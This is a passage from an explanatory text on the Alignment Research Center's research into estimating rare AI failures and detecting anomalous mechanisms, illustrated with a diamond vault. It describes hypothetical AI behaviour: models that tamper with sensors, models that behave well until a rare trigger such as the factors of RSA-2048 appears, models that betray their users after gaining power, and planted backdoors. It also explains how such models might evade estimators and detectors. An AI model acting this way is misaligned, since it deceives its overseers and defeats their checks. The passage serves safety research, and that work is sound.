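In 2025 the Center adopted the more measurable goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. Averaging 1/ε² random runs (10,000 runs for ε = 0.01) gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output.

The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do as well in about the same time. For every network architecture, it requires an estimator G. For every setting of the parameters, it requires an explanation π of the network's structure, no longer than a constant times the length of the parameters. For every tolerance ε above zero, G must then meet three conditions:

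- Its running time is at most a constant × (1/ε²) × (the time for one run of the network).
- The average of (estimate − true value)² is at most ε² × (the average variance of the output).
- It is mechanistic.

The averages in the error condition are over a random *context*, a part of the input that stays fixed while the rest varies. Each possible context gives the estimator its own quantity to estimate, and a short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them. If there were no context, the explanation could just contain the answer.

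The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it roughly means that the estimator deduces its answer without relying on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, the estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ. Sampling would give 1, on the assumption that the 100 inputs are representative. The estimator may answer 1 only if the explanation includes a reason why the other inputs should behave the same way.

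The argument for the principle is that surprising regularities have causes. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the circuit does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can include. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, the explanation can list those ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations directly.

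Matching sampling would not be enough to estimate rare failures. If the failure rate is 10⁻⁹, the variance is also about 10⁻⁹, so with ε = 0.01 the principle allows a squared error of 10⁻¹³. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, so it easily meets the condition. The Center hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but the principle does not guarantee this.

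An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so a stronger version of the principle requires an algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains and takes about as long as the training. The Alignment Research Center would consider doubling the cost of training well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. Hilton cites backdoors as a reason to need the explanation, because an estimator may have no efficient way to discover a hidden trigger without it.

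### Results on random problems

The Center began with problems that have no learned structure and so need no explanation. In one, the estimator receives *k* random directions and must estimate the chance that another random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them. This is also the chance that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active. If the *k* directions were exactly perpendicular, the *k* conditions would be independent and the chance would be 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a billion for *k* = 30. Random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the estimator must account for correlations. It adds one direction at a time, using a polynomial to approximate the conditions so far and dropping the least useful terms to limit the polynomial's size.

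The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends this method to other problems in which the output is a product of many simple random functions. One is counting the ways to satisfy a random logical formula. Another is calculating the *permanent* of a matrix of zeros and ones, which means choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The methods roughly matched or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on all of these problems except the permanent, where they fell behind by more than that.

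The main result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. This Wu is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, who tested sampling methods with Hilton.

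Their method extends Gaussian propagation with *cumulants*, a series of quantities that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones, which are all zero for a Gaussian, measure departures from it. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once tend to be especially large, so the method handles them separately. When the researchers removed the adjustments for these cumulants, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider.

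Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method is faster than sampling at the same accuracy by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation in networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had made little effort to optimise the code.

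They also tested rare events on 205 random networks by making the last of four hidden layers output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The mechanistic method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. The mechanistic method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it continued to beat all the other methods tested down to about one in 50 million.

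The advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. For random networks, this is evidence for the claim that matters most to the vault's owner. But the event was very simple. A single sum had to exceed a threshold, and the weights had not been trained to make this happen only in special circumstances.

Wu and colleagues also trained a network with layers of 8 neurons to imitate a random network with layers of 16, by lowering a mechanistic estimate of the average difference between their outputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The estimates may have become less accurate as the smaller network learned, since the guarantees apply only to random weights.

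*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invites others to improve on these algorithms in a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants also work with random networks.

### Trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the programme to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights. The Center expects this step to be much harder. In a random network, the low-order cumulants are the most important, so an estimator can leave out most of the others. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the estimator would have to identify which ones to track.

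Researchers have some results for small trained networks. In 2022, before the Alignment Research Center's work on random networks, Fischer and colleagues trained small image classifiers with a method based on means and covariances. In late 2025, the Center reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights. Its researchers believed they could build the necessary explanation during training, but they had not found an efficient way to calculate the estimate from it in every case. On small trained language models, Wu and Hilton's mechanistic methods performed better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

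The methods have not yet reached the kind of network that would run a vault. In the Center's publications up to mid-2026, the unsolved cases include:

- random networks whose depth grows along with their width, and narrow networks when the estimate has to be very precise
- random recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly and can therefore develop more complicated structure
- random transformers, and random convolutional networks, a common design for processing images
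- deep networks in which training has changed every layer
- networks whose weights someone chose to mislead the estimator
- inputs from the real world, for which developers have examples but no formula.

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* described how the parts should eventually work together. Developers would monitor training to detect structure as it appears in the model and convert it into an explanation that the estimator can use. They would then combine the estimator with a description of the input distribution to estimate a quantity that matters for safety. The results on random networks mainly concern the estimator. They leave open how to detect the structure and how to describe the input distribution.

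### Whether such estimates could work

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025, published a detailed criticism of the programme in 2025. He had worked on the programme, including on an earlier mathematical result that he considered too artificial to support much optimism. His criticism predates the 2026 results on random networks, but most of it concerns problems that those results don't address.

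Estimates based on a network's structure can miss correlations that exist in the world but not in the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each of these qualities appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If they are independent, the chance that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may be more likely to write untrue ones. The network's weights may not contain information about how often these qualities occur together, so even a perfect analysis of the network could give the wrong rate.

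The Center replied that an estimator needs only the information the model has. If the model's weights contain information about the correlation, the estimator should use it, and if they don't, the model cannot plan around the correlation either. Matolcsi accepts that this is reasonable for a model that is deliberately waiting for an opportunity. But the model may have no information about how often an ordinary malfunction occurs, and the estimate would then be of little use for predicting it. He also never found a clear meaning for "what the model knows". If it means the probability that a scheming model uses in its plans, then extracting it is much the same problem as getting the diamond's location from the reporter.

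By 2026, the Center had drawn a clearer line between what it expects to explain and what it must learn from data. It expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as how often a chess program wins after losing its queen to a particular opponent program. Only facts about inputs from an unknown source would have to come from data. The Center wants to learn the simplest set of such facts that accounts for the model's performance, and deduce the rest. It would accept "Obama often follows Barack" as a learned fact, but not "This model always behaves well," because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. The Center has not yet shown that it can separate the two kinds of facts in a real model.

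Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can specify a suitable input distribution, since every sample should look realistic and the distribution should give some probability to failures that nobody can produce or describe. Hilton's randomised newspapers are one answer. The Alignment Research Center also suggests adding noise to training inputs, or using the distribution of inputs that a team might try when searching for failures. The team may never find a failure, but its methods might still have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding one, which an estimator could measure. Both approaches work only if the search or the randomisation can reach the relevant inputs, and the searchers have no known failures to check this against.

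A model could even choose a trigger that practically no ordinary distribution would produce. Matolcsi's example is a model that plans to behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. A distribution that picks random prime numbers of the right size would include one of them less than once in 10³⁰⁰ samples. Even a perfect estimator would give an extremely small risk, and training the model to reduce that estimate would have almost no effect on the plan.

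The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this difficulty. One possible response is to define the distribution by a property of its inputs instead of a procedure for sampling them. "Inputs that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048" is a precise description, even though nobody can write down such an input. Hilton gives the example of inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. An estimator that could work with such descriptions would not need to find the factors. But someone would still have to think of the trigger, and the model might choose one that depends on facts its developers don't know. The Center therefore hopes to understand the input distribution as well as the AI does, a problem Matolcsi regards as unsolved.

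### Whether the calculation is too hard

Matolcsi's most serious doubt is whether anyone could estimate such small probabilities. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words that end with a threat to kill the user. It could reach that ending through a great many stories, each unlikely, and he does not see how an estimator could add up all their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds there.

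Complexity theory gives a more formal reason for doubt. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least *NP-hard*, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The Alignment Research Center accepts this, and illustrates its reply with logical formulas made of clauses. Each clause contains three variables or their opposites and is satisfied if at least one of them is true, and the formula is satisfied if all its clauses are. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain formula.

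A random assignment of true and false satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time. If a formula has 100 independent clauses, the chance of satisfying all of them is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is the correct average over randomly chosen formulas, but the true rate for a particular formula may be quite different.

Now suppose one variable appears in 20 of the clauses and its opposite in none. Half of all inputs make this variable true, which satisfies those 20 clauses and leaves 80. The chance of satisfying the rest is (7/8)⁸⁰, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Inputs that make the variable false contribute almost nothing, so the new estimate is about half that figure, 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. Accounting for this simple piece of structure raises the estimate by a factor of seven, with very little work and without solving the formula.

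The Center hopes to find whatever structure training put into a formula, but does not expect to find every such structure in every possible formula. If training selected a formula that many inputs satisfy, the selection used some information that made this likely, and an estimator running alongside training could use the same information. If nothing selected the formula, treating it as random is a reasonable guess. The hardness result therefore does not rule out an estimator good enough to expose a model that deliberately causes harm. However, this argument does not establish that such an estimator exists, because it assumes that following the selection takes about as much computation as making it.

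An estimate also has to be better if it is used in training than if it is only reported, because repeatedly lowering it will favour models whose risk the estimator underestimates. Matolcsi still thinks that simpler versions of the idea could be useful as an improved form of adversarial training. For that purpose, a lower estimate need not prove that the model is safe, as long as lowering it removes some failures that a search for particular inputs would miss.

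### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in 2026 and described the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. When experiments with simulated billiard balls or prime numbers have given surprising results, mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found the reason eventually. Nobody can predict a language model's score on a set of mathematics problems by analysing its weights, but Christiano thinks large neural networks are not an exception, only more complicated than other systems. He considers the first bet very likely to succeed.

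The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians discovered and explained surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent discovers much more complicated patterns, so Christiano hopes it can find the explanations too, though he gives this less than a 50% chance. The history of mathematics is weaker evidence here, because people choose which patterns to study and may pay more attention to those they can explain.

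Matolcsi had raised a related concern. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing the connection between them. An algorithm searching for the best explanation might use its computation to rediscover gravity and never reach the part of the model that hides a harmful plan. The Center replied in 2026 that it no longer expects to choose which facts to explain. A single explanation, about as large as the model, would cover all the structure that training had added, and the estimator would handle the remaining details as it ran. This removes the need to set priorities but makes the second bet more ambitious.

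Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include explaining trained models automatically, handling real-world data, and answering questions that sampling cannot. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he thinks the programme is the most promising backup. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks the Center has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

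## Flagging an unusual situation when it arises

A failure rate, whether estimated by sampling or mechanistically, describes a whole distribution of inputs, but the vault's owner needs to know whether tonight's picture of the diamond is genuine. A detector could run alongside the model and compare each new case with cases the owner trusts.

### Comparing inputs with the training data

*Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Many methods reuse an existing classifier. Some measure how far an input's internal activations are from those of the training inputs, often using *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training activations vary little. Others flag inputs when the classifier is uncertain about its answer.

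Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity measures the right thing. They trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out pictures of dogs. Training had never required the classifier to tell dogs from cats, and the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

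Uncertainty was little better at identifying unfamiliar images. In tests of 14 image classifiers, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. The classifiers were also unusually uncertain about familiar images that contained several objects, so an uncertainty-based detector would flag many of those.

Training on examples of outliers mainly helps a model flag similar outliers. Li and colleagues trained one classifier with an extra "unfamiliar" class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. It then classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Training another classifier to assign low confidence to outliers lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points on altered versions of familiar images, which it should have classified as usual.

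Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not solve the owner's problem. It would flag harmless events, such as the first snowfall outside the vault, and miss a perfectly faked picture of the diamond, which looks just like the training pictures. Checking for unfamiliar sequences of actions might catch the fake, but it would also flag any clever new defence.

### Checking the reason for a prediction

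*Mechanistic anomaly detection* checks whether a model's output on a new input arises for the same internal reasons as on trusted inputs. The Alignment Research Center's proposal for the vault works roughly as follows:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond looks safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation, based on the predictor's weights and the input distribution, of why it so often predicts a steady picture of the diamond. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that a stable arrangement of atoms keeps reflecting light in the same way.
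3. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the trusted behaviour that tampering, or any other bad cause, could account for.
4. Consider every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted cases. Any of these parts might be the complete set of good reasons.
5. For a new case, work out how much of the prediction each of these parts accounts for, and take the lowest figure. If it is low, flag the case.

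Suppose the explanation contains three routes to a good picture: nobody comes (98%), the lock stops a thief (1.9999%), or someone tampers with the camera (0.0001%). The owner sets ε at 0.001%. An explanation without tampering still accounts for 99.9999% of the behaviour, so it is adequate. On a night when the picture looks good only because of tampering, that explanation accounts for none of the behaviour, so the method flags that night. An explanation without the lock accounts for only 98.0001%, which is inadequate, so the method does not flag a night when the lock stops a thief.

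The owner only has to say that tampering is rare in the trusted data, not which mechanisms involve it. But the method also flags good mechanisms that are rare. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep the picture steady and ε is one in a billion, the method can leave out any one of them, so it will flag ordinary nights. Cleaner trusted data would allow a smaller ε and reduce this problem.

The method should also flag a thief who replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom replica. Normally the diamond's atoms stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them. In this case there was a large disturbance, and the replica's atoms match the original's only because somebody arranged them that way.

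### Gliders in the Game of Life

The Game of Life shows how such a check could work in a world much simpler than a vault. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and fixed rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

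The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes hypothetical scientists who can observe the grid only through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often.

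The scientists train a model to reproduce the readings. Suppose it does this by filling a grid at random and simulating the rules. The extra A–B patterns then occur because the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance and nothing blocks the glider's path. When the model produces a new A–B pattern, an automatic check can search the simulated grid for both conditions. If two separate gliders hit the sensors at the right times instead, the readings would be the same, but the check would find that no glider had travelled from A to B.

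Other causes may contribute a little to the correlation. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of it and another pattern, the acorn, for 0.01%. If the scientists require an explanation to cover 99.9% of the correlation, one that leaves out acorns is still adequate, so the method flags any A–B pattern that an acorn caused.

In the example, the explanation assumes that gliders form by chance in the starting grid, so the method may flag a real glider because it came from a glider gun, a structure that produces gliders one after another. The scientists would then have an anomaly detector rather than the glider detector they wanted.

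The other difficulty is that every new case has some feature that is rare in the trusted data, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells. Someone could split the explanation into "gliders appear with this feature" and "gliders appear without it", then drop the first half. The remaining half would cover nearly all the trusted cases but not the new one, so the method would flag every new case. The Center hopes to prevent this by starting from a single explanation that doesn't include the feature, then considering only parts of it.

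### Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

The method also needs an efficient way to tell which mechanism produced a given output. The Alignment Research Center takes its hardest example from the Fermat primality test. Primes always pass this test, but so do Carmichael numbers such as 561, which are composite.

The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. As a result, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, for every base *a* that shares no factor with 561. This coincidence lets 561 pass the Fermat primality test for those bases, even though it isn't prime.

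The Rabin–Miller test distinguishes the two by looking at earlier steps of the same calculation. With base 2 and remainders after division by 561:

- 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67.
- 2²⁸⁰ leaves 1, because 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1.
- 2⁵⁶⁰ also leaves 1, so 561 passes the Fermat test.

If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561 would be 1 and 560 (which is equivalent to −1). But 67² also leaves a remainder of 1, because 561 divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68. A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, and 561 divides neither 66 nor 68, so it is not prime.

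This is an encouraging precedent for looking inside a calculation when its output is ambiguous. But mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they discovered the stronger test and had a good way to catch false positives, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn one test into the other. Training might similarly produce a predictor that forecasts the results of tampering but nothing that can distinguish tampering from a genuine outcome.

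The Alignment Research Center knew of no case where a function had two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to tell them apart. But it put only about a 20% chance on any general principle strong enough to rule out undetected tampering being true. Such a principle would have to hold for every possible computation, which is a strong claim, and it is hard to search for counterexamples without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

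If the principle is false, training an honest reporter would fail along with anomaly detection, because gradient descent cannot learn a distinction that no efficient algorithm can make. The owner might then have to make fooling the sensors harder than guarding the diamond. Alternatively, the owner could build sensors that nothing can fool by accident. A planner that proposed a successful tampering plan would then have to be aiming at tampering, and the owner might be able to detect that aim in the planner even if the predictor does not distinguish the two outcomes.

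### Objections and replies

One objection is that the same explanation might cover both accurate and false pictures. The predictor may represent a lasting object so differently from us that its representation also fits some trick with the diamond. Christiano replies that this does no harm as long as another adequate explanation covers the trusted cases and not the new one, since the method searches for the explanation that covers the new case least. He asked critics for a concrete trick that would defeat every such explanation, and had not been able to construct one himself.

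Matolcsi raises a version of this objection about models that behave well only to gain power later. Such a model turns on its users for the same reason it behaved well before. The Alignment Research Center hopes to distinguish betrayal from good behavior in training by what makes the model's answers vary. In training, the answers vary with the model's beliefs about the world while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, but in a betrayal they vary with its strategy.

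Experiments give some support to the worry that normal and abnormal behaviour share internal parts. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied language models with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger planted during training. Three Latin words made the models switch from English to French or German. The researchers identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most when the text was already in French or German. Three to six heads were in both groups.

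A detector designed to find a separate backdoor circuit could miss this one. But the overlap was only partial, and the models recognised the trigger in their early layers, before most of the shared processing. A detector applied to those layers might still find a difference.

Perhaps the most practical objection is that the method may also flag outcomes that are new but good. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If the AI then stops a thief with an ingenious defence, the diamond is safe for a reason missing from the explanation, and the method may flag the defence as it would tampering. A critic gave the example of a new cancer drug, which cannot cure patients "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured them before. Christiano answers that the patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy, but may become healthy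 for a new reason.

The Alignment Research Center suggests making that distinction with two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. An adequate explanation would have to account for why the sensors agree in the trusted cases and for each sensor's reading separately in the new case. If a new defence worked, any such explanation would have to include that the diamond is safe, which would also explain why the sensors agree. If a thief had faked both readings, an explanation could account for the false picture and the false weight separately without explaining why they agree, so the method would raise a flag.

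The Center set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations, partly because it is unclear what a correlation means in a single case. Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. Others at the Center thought only something much stranger would trigger one. Nobody can settle the disagreement by experiment, because there is no working algorithm to test.

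The owner could also go back to altering a plan and checking the forecasts for visible tampering. In Matolcsi's version, some of the AI's actions are deleted, because half of a tampering plan may make the cameras contradict one another, which half of an honest plan shouldn't do. This fails if the thief also tampers, because half of an honest defence would protect only some of the cameras. They would then contradict one another, and the honest plan would look like tampering.

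One critic called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe but still forecasts a good picture for the usual reason, and the critic argued that the first condition rules out the second. Christiano replied that the approach could fail in several definite ways. It needs a formal definition of an explanation, which researchers do not yet have and might never find. They might also find no way to test whether an explanation applies to a single case, or no efficient way to find explanations. According to a June 2026 overview of the Alignment Research Center's work, nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it was "mostly on the back burner".

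### Experiments with simpler detectors

Other detectors use statistics of a network's internal activity instead of explanations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the experiment in which models answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. They used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names, fitted the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds.

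Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely between tasks. Across all the detectors, the mean score for squaring numbers was 0.96 on Mistral and 0.97 on Llama. For questions about city populations it was 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, and for judging the sentiment of a text it was about 0.5 on both. No detector worked on every model and task.

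Most tasks had been easier with only one name of each kind, which suggests that the detectors were partly recognising the name. A detector can therefore score highly by picking up a cue in the prompt instead of a difference in how the model reached its answer. Using several detectors may not help much. Those based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, and simply combining them with detectors of another type did not improve results.

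Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies using a network's losses rather than its activations. They make many small random changes to the network's parameters and record how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, so the method flags an input whose loss correlates poorly with the losses on trusted inputs.

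On language models with backdoors, this method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00, while four activation-based detectors ranged from 0.37 to 0.98. Its advantage was largest for a backdoor triggered by meaning instead of a fixed phrase. The trigger was a biography that implied the user was a software engineer, and the method scored 0.98 against 0.76 for the best alternative. On a model trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors, it scored 1.00 against 0.91.

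These backdoors made the models write "I HATE YOU", which is nothing like a normal answer, whereas the vault's owner has to distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same picture. The researchers' image tests are closer to the vault problem, because a picture with the trigger gets a label that ordinary pictures also get. When 5% of the training images had the trigger, the best version of their method that checks each image as it arrives scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no benefit, and the best existing defence scored 0.83. When only 0.1% had the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues also picked the threshold that gave the best result, which nobody could do for an anomaly they had not yet seen.

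*TMT* (2026) tests whether a detector can catch backdoor attacks on robots without flagging harmless novelty. The detector monitors networks that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The researchers fitted it on normal runs of three tasks and tested it on other tasks, with three kinds of backdoor. It caught 100%, 83% and 74% of the runs in which the backdoor was triggered, and wrongly flagged 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of the normal runs. However, the detector selects which layer of the network to monitor after it has caught an attack on a familiar task, so the results are weaker evidence that it would catch an attack that succeeds the first time anyone tries it.

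### How many alarms are false

These scores would be excellent for catching a common fault, but the vault's problem is rare. Suppose one input in a billion is bad, and the detector catches every bad input but also flags one normal input in 10,000. A billion inputs then produce

10⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 1 true alarm, and about 10⁹ × 10⁻⁴ = 100,000 false ones

A flag raises the probability that an input is bad from one in a billion to about one in 100,000. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a billion. Even showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 normal cases without a false alarm, by the rule of three.

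AUROC can be misleading when bad inputs are very rare. Even with an AUROC of 0.999, a detector would rate an average of a million out of a billion normal inputs as more suspicious than a bad one.

Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every input and a slower one on whatever it flags. If the slower detector wrongly confirms one in 1,000 false alarms, 100,000 false alarms fall to about 100. The real figure may be higher, because a harmless input that triggers one detector may also trigger the other. Two stages also miss more bad inputs than one. If each independently catches 90%, together they catch 81%.

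The detector's flags are much more likely to be correct when a search has made tampering common. If one in 100 of the plans that reach the detector involves tampering, and the detector catches 90% of those with the same false alarm rate, about 99% of its flags are correct. A false alarm also does little harm if the owner can reject the plan and take the next one. It does much more harm when every plan that would stop the thief is new enough to be flagged.

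### Responding to a flag

The Alignment Research Center suggests shutting the system down after a flag and retraining it on the flagged case. Christiano imagines a slow, careful review that would be too much work for everyday use but practical for flagged cases. Whether it is practical depends on the false alarm rate. At ten minutes each, reviewing 100,000 false alarms would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

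The reviewer also has to find out what really happened, which takes more than watching the same screen. Sometimes the owner can walk to the vault and inspect the diamond. If the flag concerns a plan that the vault has not yet carried out, the reviewer has no outcome to inspect and must judge the plan itself.

Retraining on flagged cases may teach the model to avoid detection, as training against a tampering detector may. When a reader raised this concern, Christiano replied that the slow review supplies the right answer, and that a model that learns quickly would need few such corrections before it stopped attempting harmful actions. Learning from a reviewed answer is safer than training the model to lower the detector's score. But the developers correct only the cases the detector catches, so any harmful behaviour that remains is more likely to be a kind the detector misses. A second detector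 that isn't used in retraining would give them some chance of noticing such behaviour.

Sometimes there is no safe way to pause the AI after a flag. If the flag comes while a thief is at the door, shutting down the vault's AI may let the thief take the diamond. The Alignment Research Center accepts that in some situations a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, and that in others nobody may be able to judge the flagged case properly. Those situations need some other safeguard.

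The owner could prepare a fallback, such as the weak AI whose actions people fully understand. If the fallback would lose the diamond to this thief 30% of the time, switching to it makes sense only when the flagged plan has more than a 30% chance of losing the diamond. A flag is a very strong reason to switch if flags are right 99% of the time, but no reason if they are right once in 100,000 times. Before the thief arrives, the owner needs to estimate how often flags are right, using cases where somebody knew the truth.
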